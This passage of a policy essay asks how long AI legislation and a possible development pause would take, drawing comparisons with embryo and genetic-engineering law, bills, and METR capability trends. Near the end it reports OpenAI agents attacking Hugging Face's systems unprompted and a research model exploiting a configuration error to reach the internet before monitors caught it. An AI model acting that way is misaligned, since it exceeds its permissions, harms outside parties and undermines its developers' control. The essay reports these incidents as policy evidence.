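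Britain offers the cleanest comparison with biotechnology because the same institutions took twelve years to legislate on embryos. The government consulted on AI regulation in 2023 and responded in February 2024. Labour won that year's election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2026 a minister, asked for a timetable, would say only that the government "does not speculate on legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

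Others in Parliament have been more active. Lord Holmes of Richmond's bill to regulate AI passed the House of Lords in under six months, from November 2023 to May 2024, but never reached the Commons, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* records. He reintroduced it in 2025. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a general AI law and a single regulator. Sobel chairs that committee too. The years since early 2024 therefore aren't strictly idle time, but they resemble the period after Warnock reported, when private members introduced bills and the government did not.

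In Washington the slow start goes back to 2023. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, held much of its work on AI in private meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, who objected at the time, regard that as a consequential mistake. Congress has since considered several broader bills:

- The FRONTIER Act, which House members from both parties introduced in July 2026, would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
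- A draft by Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. By the end of September the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- Senator John Kennedy planned an AI "kill switch" bill, and Senator Josh Hawley had one on safety. In mid-September neither had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

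Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again, as Canadian ministers did with their fertility bill. The Democrats, who won the November elections, want to move quickly. Senators have been debating how to do so, and one proposed a special committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

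A federal law could also undo some of the state laws, including California's. The Senate draft would override them, and a House draft from June would have done so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

### Faster laws or easier questions?

The case that AI law is faster starts with a comparison to IVF. British ministers were only just setting up Warnock's committee four years after the first IVF birth. In the same time since ChatGPT's release, the EU, South Korea and three American states have enacted AI statutes, and Congress has passed a narrower one. Politicians paid attention to AI much earlier than they did to IVF, and idle time varied more than any other part of the biotechnology record.

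Legislators who considered whether to stop developers from building or releasing an AI system have usually dropped the idea. This happened in California and New York, and Congress has produced only drafts. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained that legislation "moves very slowly" and that transparency laws were not enough. Amodei wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, and critics suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its own position. His point about transparency laws is still sound, because California could enforce SB 53 perfectly and have no power under it to keep a dangerous model off the market.

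As with biotechnology, counting only the laws that passed makes AI lawmaking look faster than it is. Canada's government introduced a broad AI bill in June 2022, but it died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament.

The second reading fits the evidence better, though the EU's power to withdraw models is an exception. Legislators have been quick to pass disclosure rules, as well as narrow bans that almost everyone supports. Their one broad law took as much work as its biotechnology counterparts. It is too early to tell whether the reading holds for superintelligence, because bills to ban it reached Congress and the Commons only in September. If the British government and President Trump, who rejects international control of AI, don't want a ban, then there is no statute partly because they have chosen to let companies continue, and more deliberation might not change that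 choice.

### Starting the clock in 2018, 2022 or 2023

Much of the disagreement about speed comes down to when the count begins. The next table measures each law from the EU's expert group, from the release of ChatGPT and from the open letter that called for a pause:

| Law | From June 2018 | From November 2022 | From March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | 6 | 1½ | 1¼ |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 6½ | 2 | 1¾ |
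| California, SB 53 | 7¼ | 2¾ | 2½ |
| New York, RAISE Act | 7½ | 3 | 2¾ |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 8 | 3¾ | 3¼ |
| US or UK ban on superintelligence | 8½ so far | 4 so far | 3¾ so far |

The AI Act, counted from 2018, took about as long as Germany's embryo law did from the start of its inquiry. Counting from 2022 makes the Act look four times as fast, but only because that leaves out more than four years of earlier EU work. People who argue that democracies can keep up with AI will naturally prefer the later date, while those who argue for a long pause will prefer the earlier one.

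No single start date fits the whole EU AI Act. Politicians in Brussels took up automated decisions about jobs and credit in 2018, but they didn't seriously take up general-purpose models until after ChatGPT's release. The first set of rules therefore took six years and the second took a year and a half, so an average would not reflect how long either one took.

For the American states, 2018 is too early to start counting, because hardly any state legislators were thinking about frontier models then. Spring 2023 is a more reasonable start and gives California a lag of two and a half years, close to the two and a quarter years Britain took to extend its embryo law to stem cells. California had no existing statute to extend, but it also required much less of the scientists.

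## Whether AI's many uses lengthen deliberation

Parliament's long debate over embryo research was mainly about whether scientists could experiment on embryos at all and, if so, until what day of development. AI raises dozens of questions at once, because it already affects hiring, schoolwork, policing, warfare and what people read online. If Britain took twelve years to settle one question about embryos, settling all of these might take far longer, and a pause meant to last until the public had answered them would have to be longer too.

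This argument from breadth is a natural reason to think the biotechnology record gives too small a value of N. It assumes that a society has to settle the questions together, or at least that deliberating on one slows deliberation on the others.

### A limit that anyone can count to

The 14-day rule worked as a settlement partly because it left open when a person's life begins. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that Warnock's committee set that question aside and asked how it is right to treat an embryo. The members had more than one reason for stopping at about 14 days. An embryo that young cannot feel pain, and because it can still split into twins, it is not yet a definite individual. People who cared about only one of these reasons could accept the same limit.

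Warnock later explained that the committee chose a number of days over a stage of development because "everyone can count up to 14". A scientist accused of breaking a stage-based limit could have replied that the embryo was developing slowly, and experts would have had to investigate every case. Warnock admitted that the number could have been slightly different.

But narrowing the question did not produce a quick answer. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* notes that the limit was proposed in the United States in 1979. It became law in Britain in 1990 and in Australia in 2002, and the US Congress has never enacted it. By contrast, Warnock recalled that her committee took "very little time" to agree that IVF should continue under regulation, a recommendation that covered a whole branch of medicine. The length of deliberation seems to depend more on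 how strongly people disagree than on how much the question covers.

The rule also hardly restricted scientists for its first 26 years, because until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days. Pressure to extend the limit grew once researchers could reach it. A limit on AI training low enough to matter now would cost companies money from the first day, so they would have good reason to fight it however simple it was.

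### How breadth could slow a law down

The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the US House of Representatives released in June 2026, illustrates the obstacles a broad bill faces. It is 269 pages long, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft covers cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risks, and that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

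Each subject added to an AI bill brings in people who would have ignored a narrower one. Teachers' unions may have no view on how to test a model for hacking ability, but they care about AI in schools. The House has separate committees for education, homeland security and foreign affairs, and each can ask for hearings or changes. The subjects also involve different values, so a compromise over free speech does little to settle a dispute over autonomous weapons. Sponsors then have to strike bargains across subjects. The House draft combines new federal rules with a three-year freeze on state laws about developing models, and a legislator who wants only the rules has to accept the freeze or try to remove it.

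An AI commission would also find it hard to learn everything it needed. Only one of the two obstetricians on Warnock's committee knew much about how embryos develop, but Anne McLaren and a scientific civil servant could guide the rest. No two people could guide an AI commission through labour markets, military law and computer security.

A broader law doesn't always take longer to pass, because breadth also gives legislators more to trade. The EU's AI Act covers uses from recruitment to policing, yet it took about as long as Germany's much narrower embryo law. Its drafters did keep it manageable by leaving out military uses, much as German legislators dropped the disputed parts of their embryo bill. Canada's single Act on cloning, surrogacy, donation and research took far longer, but a shorter bill had already failed there, so breadth explains at most part of the delay.

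### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology with very wide effects a *general-purpose technology*. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are standard examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three usual conditions: many industries can use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes other inventions possible or more valuable. AI meets all three, and the paper suggests that AI's indirect effects, through the inventions it leads to, may be much larger than the immediate productivity gains.

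Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use a longer list of six traits. For example, a general-purpose technology has no close substitute, and as its uses spread it very often changes political and social structures as well as the economy. It also starts out crude, usually with few uses, and nobody can say exactly when it becomes general, though the electronic computer clearly did so sometime between 1950 and 1990.

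This slow start is a problem for anyone who wants a society to finish deliberating before the technology spreads. People in 1950 could not have held a useful debate about social media. No country ever settled its law on electricity as a whole. Legislatures dealt separately with dangerous wiring, power companies' prices and the routes of power lines, and they are still passing laws on electricity more than a century later. If AI is this kind of technology, the deliberation lag for AI as a whole has no end date, so nobody can measure N for it.

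Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't distinguish it very well from biotechnology either. Bekar and colleagues note that it was clear early on that biotechnology could become one too.

### Dividing the question

A society can decide whether companies may train more capable models without first settling every use of AI, such as its use in schools. Alex Sobel relied on this distinction when he introduced his Commons bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons quotes him calling AI "the crucial technology of the 21st century", with vast benefits for science and medicine, before arguing that superintelligence was different.

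A narrow question about AI is whether anyone may train a model beyond a stated capability, such as the ability to break into computer networks without human help. A broad one is what sort of economy people want once such models exist. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored a bill that comes close to addressing each question.

His data centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, addresses the broad question. Construction could restart only after Congress had passed laws that met eight conditions. The laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, had local consent, received no subsidies and created union jobs.

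If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of becoming law within five years, the chance of meeting all of them in that time would be 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The conditions are not independent, since a Congress willing to pass one would probably favour several others and could put them all in a single bill. But the pause would last until the slowest of the eight was met, and no legislature has ever stopped a major technology from displacing workers.

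The superintelligence bill is closer to the narrow question and requires much less. Its pause would end, without further agreement in Congress, once the new agency that Sanders and Casar propose had set its rules and a process for reviewing models. Britain's embryo regulator was ready nine months after the Act creating it passed, although a new federal agency would probably need longer.

Even so, the narrow question gets wider when somebody tries to draft a law on it. The draft of Sobel's bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would have ministers restrict four skills that could lead to superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Some of these skills have ordinary uses. A bank might want an AI that can manage money unaided, and a security company might want one that finds weaknesses before criminals do. The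 bill also has to deal with free speech, because its definition of manipulation makes an exception for opinions and expression that human rights law protects.

Under the same draft, an improvement in one of these skills counts as material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful. This test is much like the stage-of-development test that Warnock rejected, in that two experts could disagree about the same model. Such a law would still be far simpler than one covering the whole economy.

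### Can people answer the narrow question first?

Most people judge a technology by what they expect it to do to them, so asking them about training limits in isolation may be unrealistic. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure a parent's disease will probably accept more risk than someone who expects to lose their job to it. The sponsors of the data centre bill combined these concerns in their findings, which list predictions of mass unemployment and constant surveillance alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

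The embryo debate supports this reply up to a point, since the public and MPs warmed to the research once they heard that it might prevent genetic disease. But MPs needed only a rough idea of the benefits. In 1990 they voted on the research without having decided who should receive embryo testing, who should pay for it or which diseases would justify it. Voters deciding on a limit for AI would likewise want to know roughly what advanced models might do to their jobs, but they wouldn't have to agree first on how to tax AI companies.

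The reason for the limit also matters. People with opposite views on work and wealth can support the same limit if the danger is that a model could kill large numbers of people or escape its developers' control. But if the main worry is unemployment, a ban on superintelligence would do little to address it, because less capable models could still replace many workers.

Campaigners may be tempted to argue about safety because it is easier to agree on. Vermeer quotes Valerie Bonham's observation that, in debates over moratoria, questions of safety and feasibility often become a way to "side-step" ethical problems that look intractable. The resulting law may then fail to address the concerns of people whose objection was ethical all along. If so, the argument would continue after the pause ended, as it did over recombinant DNA after Asilomar.

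### Genetic engineering, one use at a time

If breadth held up deliberation, it should have done so for genetic engineering, which found uses in medicine, farming, food and industry within about 20 years. American institutions dealt with those uses one at a time:

| Question | Who answered it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| How should laboratories contain modified organisms? | NIH, in guidelines of 1976 | 3 years from the scientists' first warning |
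| Can anyone patent a modified organism? | The Supreme Court, in 1980 | 8 years from the patent application |
| May companies sell human insulin made by bacteria? | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in 1982 | 4 years from its first production in a laboratory |
| May companies sell a modified animal as food? | The FDA, for a salmon, in 2015 | 20 years from the company's first approach |
| Must food labels mention genetic modification? | Congress, in 2016 | 22 years from the first modified food on sale |

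The argument over labels lasted more than five times as long as the approval of insulin, but people with diabetes did not have to wait for that argument to end. Only labelling needed a new statute. Genetic engineering as a whole had a lag of 43 years from the first warning to the labelling law, but this does not mean scientists should have paused it for 43 years.

Legislators are already dividing up AI in the same way. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists separate bills in Congress on copyright, AI-made images of child abuse, fake intimate images and financial crime. In Britain, the minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in November 2025 that a range of existing rules already applied to AI, according to Parallel Parliament. Even the wide-ranging House draft separates development from use. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the draft would suspend a state law that required audits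 during training, but not one that banned employers from using AI to discriminate in hiring.

AI's uses are harder to separate than biotechnology's, which is an important weakness in the comparison. Bacteria that make insulin are no use for growing maize, so each product needed its own research and usually its own approval. A frontier model can write software, advise patients and persuade voters as soon as its developer releases it, so one decision about training or release affects many uses at once. Vermeer suggests that different kinds of AI could follow different models of governance, but only if people can separate AI research and development in the same way. That separation is fairly easy for a hiring tool and much harder for the general model behind it.

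Deciding on each use separately therefore works only while the postponed choices remain open. Americans could still choose to label genetically modified food in 2016 because selling genetically engineered insulin in 1982 had not ruled that out. But if a society postponed the question of jobs and companies released a model that could do most office work, employers might replace workers before the society had decided whether to allow it.

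### Which question a pause would answer

AI's many uses mainly increase the number of lags. They can lengthen a particular lag when legislators put many subjects into one bill, but legislators can usually take some of those subjects out again.

How long a pause lasts depends more on the question it is meant to settle than on how many uses AI has. A pause to decide whether anyone may train models beyond a stated capability can end when a law forbids such training, allows it or sets conditions. If the pause is meant to decide what economy people want, it has no clear end, because voters reopen that question at every election. Advocates who cite AI's many uses as a reason for a longer pause should therefore say which uses the public has to decide on before the pause can end.

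## Whether AI moves too fast for the old timetables

A society can decide on AI's uses one at a time only while the later choices stay open, and AI may close them quickly. Many people think AI's speed makes timetables like Warnock's useless. Speed here can mean two things. One is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use, which largely determines how soon AI changes jobs, schools and public services. The other is growth in frontier capability, meaning what the best models can do, which matters more for dangers that need only one model and a few people, such as an attack on a country's computer networks.

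### How quickly AI has spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the usual reference for how fast technologies spread, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries after their invention. The average was 45 years, but steamships took more than a century and the internet less than a decade. Generative AI had almost no such lag. People in most countries could use ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by October 2025 the company counted 800 million weekly users.

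But Comin and Hobijn's lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, even if people do little with it at first. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a survey of Americans taken less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Nearly 40% of working-age adults used generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. Only 9% of workers used it every working day, and use at work had grown about as fast as use of the personal computer once did. The figures must be higher now, but reorganising an office around a chatbot still takes much longer than starting to use one.

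IVF spread slowly because every treatment needs a clinic, and it led to about 8 million births in its first 40 years. Genetically modified crops spread much faster where governments allowed them. American farmers began growing weedkiller-tolerant soybeans commercially in 1996, and by 2001 they grew them on 68% of the country's soybean land. Congress settled the argument over labels in 2016. AI is spreading fast, but so did these crops, and legislators could still act after the crops were almost everywhere.

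### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which can be written as:

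chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take. Models usually finish much sooner, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The people timed are new to each project, like freelancers, so an employee who knew the work could often do it faster.

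*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

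At that rate, the time horizon would grow as follows over three periods from the biotechnology record:

| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth | A 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on recombinant DNA | 7 months | About 2 | 4 times | About 100 hours |
| Warnock's inquiry | 2 years | Nearly 7 | About 100 times | About 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work |
| First IVF birth to British law | 12 years | 40 | About a trillion times | No meaningful figure |

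The table shows the scale of the mismatch and is not a forecast. The task in the last row would take everyone now employed in the world about four years. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces, and no such task is that long. The middle row is more plausible. Members of the Warnock committee could learn embryology in 1982 and still rely on most of it in 1984, but members of an AI commission would have to keep relearning their subject.

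### How far to trust the doubling time

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. One plausible kind of error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time were 10% longer, the horizons would grow 67-fold during a two-year inquiry instead of about 100-fold. At the old doubling time of seven months, they would grow only 11-fold.

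Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models progressed from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, where frontier models now are, successive doublings seem closer to equal in difficulty, but a model that can do tasks 100 times as long still isn't necessarily 100 times as capable or dangerous.

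The trend also describes work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models are improving at this too, from clearly below the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

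Ordinary work inside AI companies gives even lower figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of two or three hours, not 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that for tasks models complete 80% of the time, the lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the real-work figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

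The horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a tenfold gap between tests and real work would put real work only a year behind if both grew at the same rate. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, an inquiry into AI at work would have more time than the table suggests. An inquiry into hacking might not, because models have improved fastest at software tasks.

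Forecasts of the pace of AI progress have a mixed record. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but in November the rate was still about tenfold. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks since then. If an expert can change her mind that much in two months, a legislature should not set the length of a pause by projecting this trend over several years.

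### Why laws fall behind

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the *pacing problem*. Legislators may leave an old rule in place after the technology has outgrown it, or a new activity may spread with no rule at all. Both have happened with AI. The EU's 2021 AI proposal hardly covered general-purpose models, which came to dominate the market before the proposal became law. American companies released several generations of chatbots without any federal statute on frontier models.

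The Collingridge dilemma explains why legislating earlier often fails to solve the pacing problem. Early on, legislators do not know what they need to prevent. David Collingridge advised them to prefer choices they could easily correct later, rather than wait for better forecasts. On that advice, a short pause is better than allowing a company to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A pause that is politically hard to end loses much of this advantage.

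Amodei describes both problems from inside an AI company in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Within four years, models went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei argues that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He judged that even policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind, and at METR's rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

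Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 illustrates the Collingridge dilemma well. Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risk would take or how to test for it. It had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could leave staff spending nearly all their compliance effort on items that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the largest risks. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required disclosure first, and Amodei called for binding rules only once the risks had become clearer.

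This is a sensible order in which to legislate. It also supports writing laws that regulators can update quickly, but not halting development while Congress deliberates. The essay did not call for a pause, and Amodei's proposals for pacing AI came later. He also saw a chance for unusually fast legislation, because the risks had become visible and many voters were angry.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, expect a larger mismatch. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that once AI can do most research, it could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human institutions would not speed up to match. Warnock's committee started work in 1982, soon after the first IVF births. If embryo science had moved ten times as fast from then on, scientists would have cloned sheep and isolated human embryonic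 stem cells before the committee reported.

Their argument depends on AI speeding up research in general, and so far the evidence comes mostly from AI research. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark measure had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

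### Do institutions also slow AI's effects?

The slowness of institutions can also be reassuring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast AI affects society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for this view at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

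If they are right, legislators have more time to settle many questions about AI than the time horizons suggest. A hospital has to work out who is liable when an AI makes a mistake, retrain its staff and connect the system to its records. A government can write rules in the meantime. The low share of workers who used generative AI every day in 2024 fits their view.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about dangers that do not depend on it. A criminal group with a model that can break into hospital networks doesn't need the hospitals to adopt anything, but the hospitals have to adopt better defences, which takes them as long as any other change. Slow organisations therefore delay AI's benefits and some of its harms, but they also leave people exposed to other harms.

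Kapoor and colleagues put their main hope in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They regard it as the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks, and criticise those who rely mainly on slowing capabilities. But they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. If organisations need years to build resilience, that time could be useful even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about AI.

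### Would faster AI need a longer pause?

The speed of AI development is a reason to consider a pause, but the pause only needs to provide whatever extra time a society needs to decide. Suppose a society needs three years to decide whether companies may train models beyond some limit. If the companies would otherwise take five years to reach that limit, the society can decide in time without a pause. If they would take two years, a one-year pause is enough. If they are about to reach it now, the pause has to last three years.

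If deliberation takes three years, the pause would not have to last longer than that even if AI were advancing ten times as fast, because companies that have stopped get no closer to the point where a decision would come too late. In general, if deliberation takes *D* years and the technology would otherwise reach that point in *T* years, the pause needs to last *D* minus *T* years, or zero if *T* is larger. Faster progress reduces *T*, so it can lengthen the pause up to *D* years but no further. A government that halts AI work when it opens an inquiry and lets development resume when it reaches a decision needs a pause of *D* years, whatever the speed.

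The 40 doublings in 12 years are therefore a reason to start deliberating early, and perhaps to start a pause early, but not to make the pause last 12 years. People also lose more from each month of waiting when progress is fast, at least if the AI they forgo would have sped up medical research as much as its developers hope.

All this assumes that the pause stops whatever was taking away the chance to decide. If progress continued at a quarter of its normal rate, a three-year pause would still allow nine months' worth of normal progress, or two and a half doublings at METR's current rate. Extending the pause would allow even more, so a government in this position would do better to widen what the pause covers or decide sooner.

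### What continues during a pause

A halt on training new models would leave existing ones in use. Employers would keep finding tasks for them, schools would keep adapting to them, and programmers would build better tools around them. AI would therefore keep changing jobs even if the pause were meant to let the public decide about jobs first. The pause would mainly give the public time to decide about more capable models.

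Chips would also keep improving. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn et al., 2023) estimated that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing developers need, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months.

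If both trends continued through a two-year pause, a developer would need an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance, and each unit would cost about half as much. The total cost would fall to about a sixteenth, so more companies and governments could afford to break the pause. A legal limit on computing used in training would have to fall by a factor of eight over those two years to prohibit models of the same performance.

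Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers often need large training runs to find out which ideas work. AI that does research could offset some of this slowdown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether such AI could keep speeding up progress with a fixed amount of computing power. Recent gains at Anthropic persuaded him that extra research labour helps more than some economists had thought, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will hold back progress later and that some of the most useful algorithms only work at larger scales.

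So a pause limited to large training runs would give societies more time, but how much is uncertain. A wider pause could also restrict chip production or research on algorithms. Officials could monitor a chip factory fairly easily, but would find it much harder to stop researchers from having ideas or testing them in small experiments.

### Learning from daily use

AI is easier for the public to deliberate about than embryo research in one respect, because people can try it for themselves. In 1985 MPs had to rely on scientists and campaigners to explain what embryo research was for. Hundreds of millions of people have asked a chatbot for advice or watched one make something up, and many have an opinion about what AI will do to their work. This should shorten the time members of an inquiry spend learning the basics.

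During a pause on training, people could still gain experience of AI by using existing models, and researchers could go on studying them. A halt on embryo research in 1985, by contrast, would have deprived MPs of much of their evidence. A pause would also give people time to judge the latest models properly. At present, someone who formed a view of AI from the chatbots of 2023 is judging models that companies have since replaced many times over.

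However, daily use is a poor guide to the most serious risks. People who use AI to write emails learn almost nothing about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. They also don't see what developers haven't yet released. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) accepts that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories. Ordinary users can't find that out, so an inquiry would need access to the companies.

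Using AI also makes people dependent on it. An office that has stopped hiring junior staff because AI does their work will resist a law that takes the AI away, even if its employees understand the technology much better than they did in 2023. Because AI spreads so quickly, people learn about it sooner than they learned about IVF, but they may also have less time before it becomes hard to give up.

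## What it changes that a few companies build frontier AI

In 1974, the scientists who asked for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments were doing those experiments themselves. Paul Berg and most of the other signatories worked in universities or research institutes and relied heavily on public grants. Colleagues who ignored their letter risked their reputations, and once NIH made its 1976 guidelines a condition of funding, they risked their grants too. A scientist who waited seven months might miss a discovery, but few investors had money at stake.

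Three private companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models that the public can use. Epoch AI found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. The US government stopped gain-of-function experiments in 2014 by withholding new grants. Withholding grants would not stop AI companies that raise their own money, so the government would need legal powers or the companies' agreement to halt their work.

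Other developers are not far behind. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average. If only the leaders stopped, followers who kept up their speed would catch up within that time. They would probably slow down, though, because they learn much from the leaders' models.

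### How quickly OpenAI stopped

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

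The next halt came within weeks. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job.

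The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 needed 39 signatures, while OpenAI could pause its own work without anyone else's agreement. A government that wanted a wider halt would have to order a handful of developers and the owners of their data centres to stop. Those data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments depended on researchers' goodwill, because an experiment needed only a laboratory bench and some enzymes, and inspectors could not have found every one.

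But the pauses were narrow and OpenAI set the terms. Le Recul, a French site that tests AI companies' promises, points out in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the September pause. Even the starting date was unclear to outsiders. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on the pause on 25 September, five days after the date OpenAI later gave. OpenAI was also the judge of when to end the pause, since it said it would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards.

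OpenAI's competitors did not have to join in either. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI reported that the new security measures were very costly and delayed its research, but two weeks is too short to test whether a company could stay stopped for a year while its investors waited and its rivals kept training.

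### What the companies spend on politics

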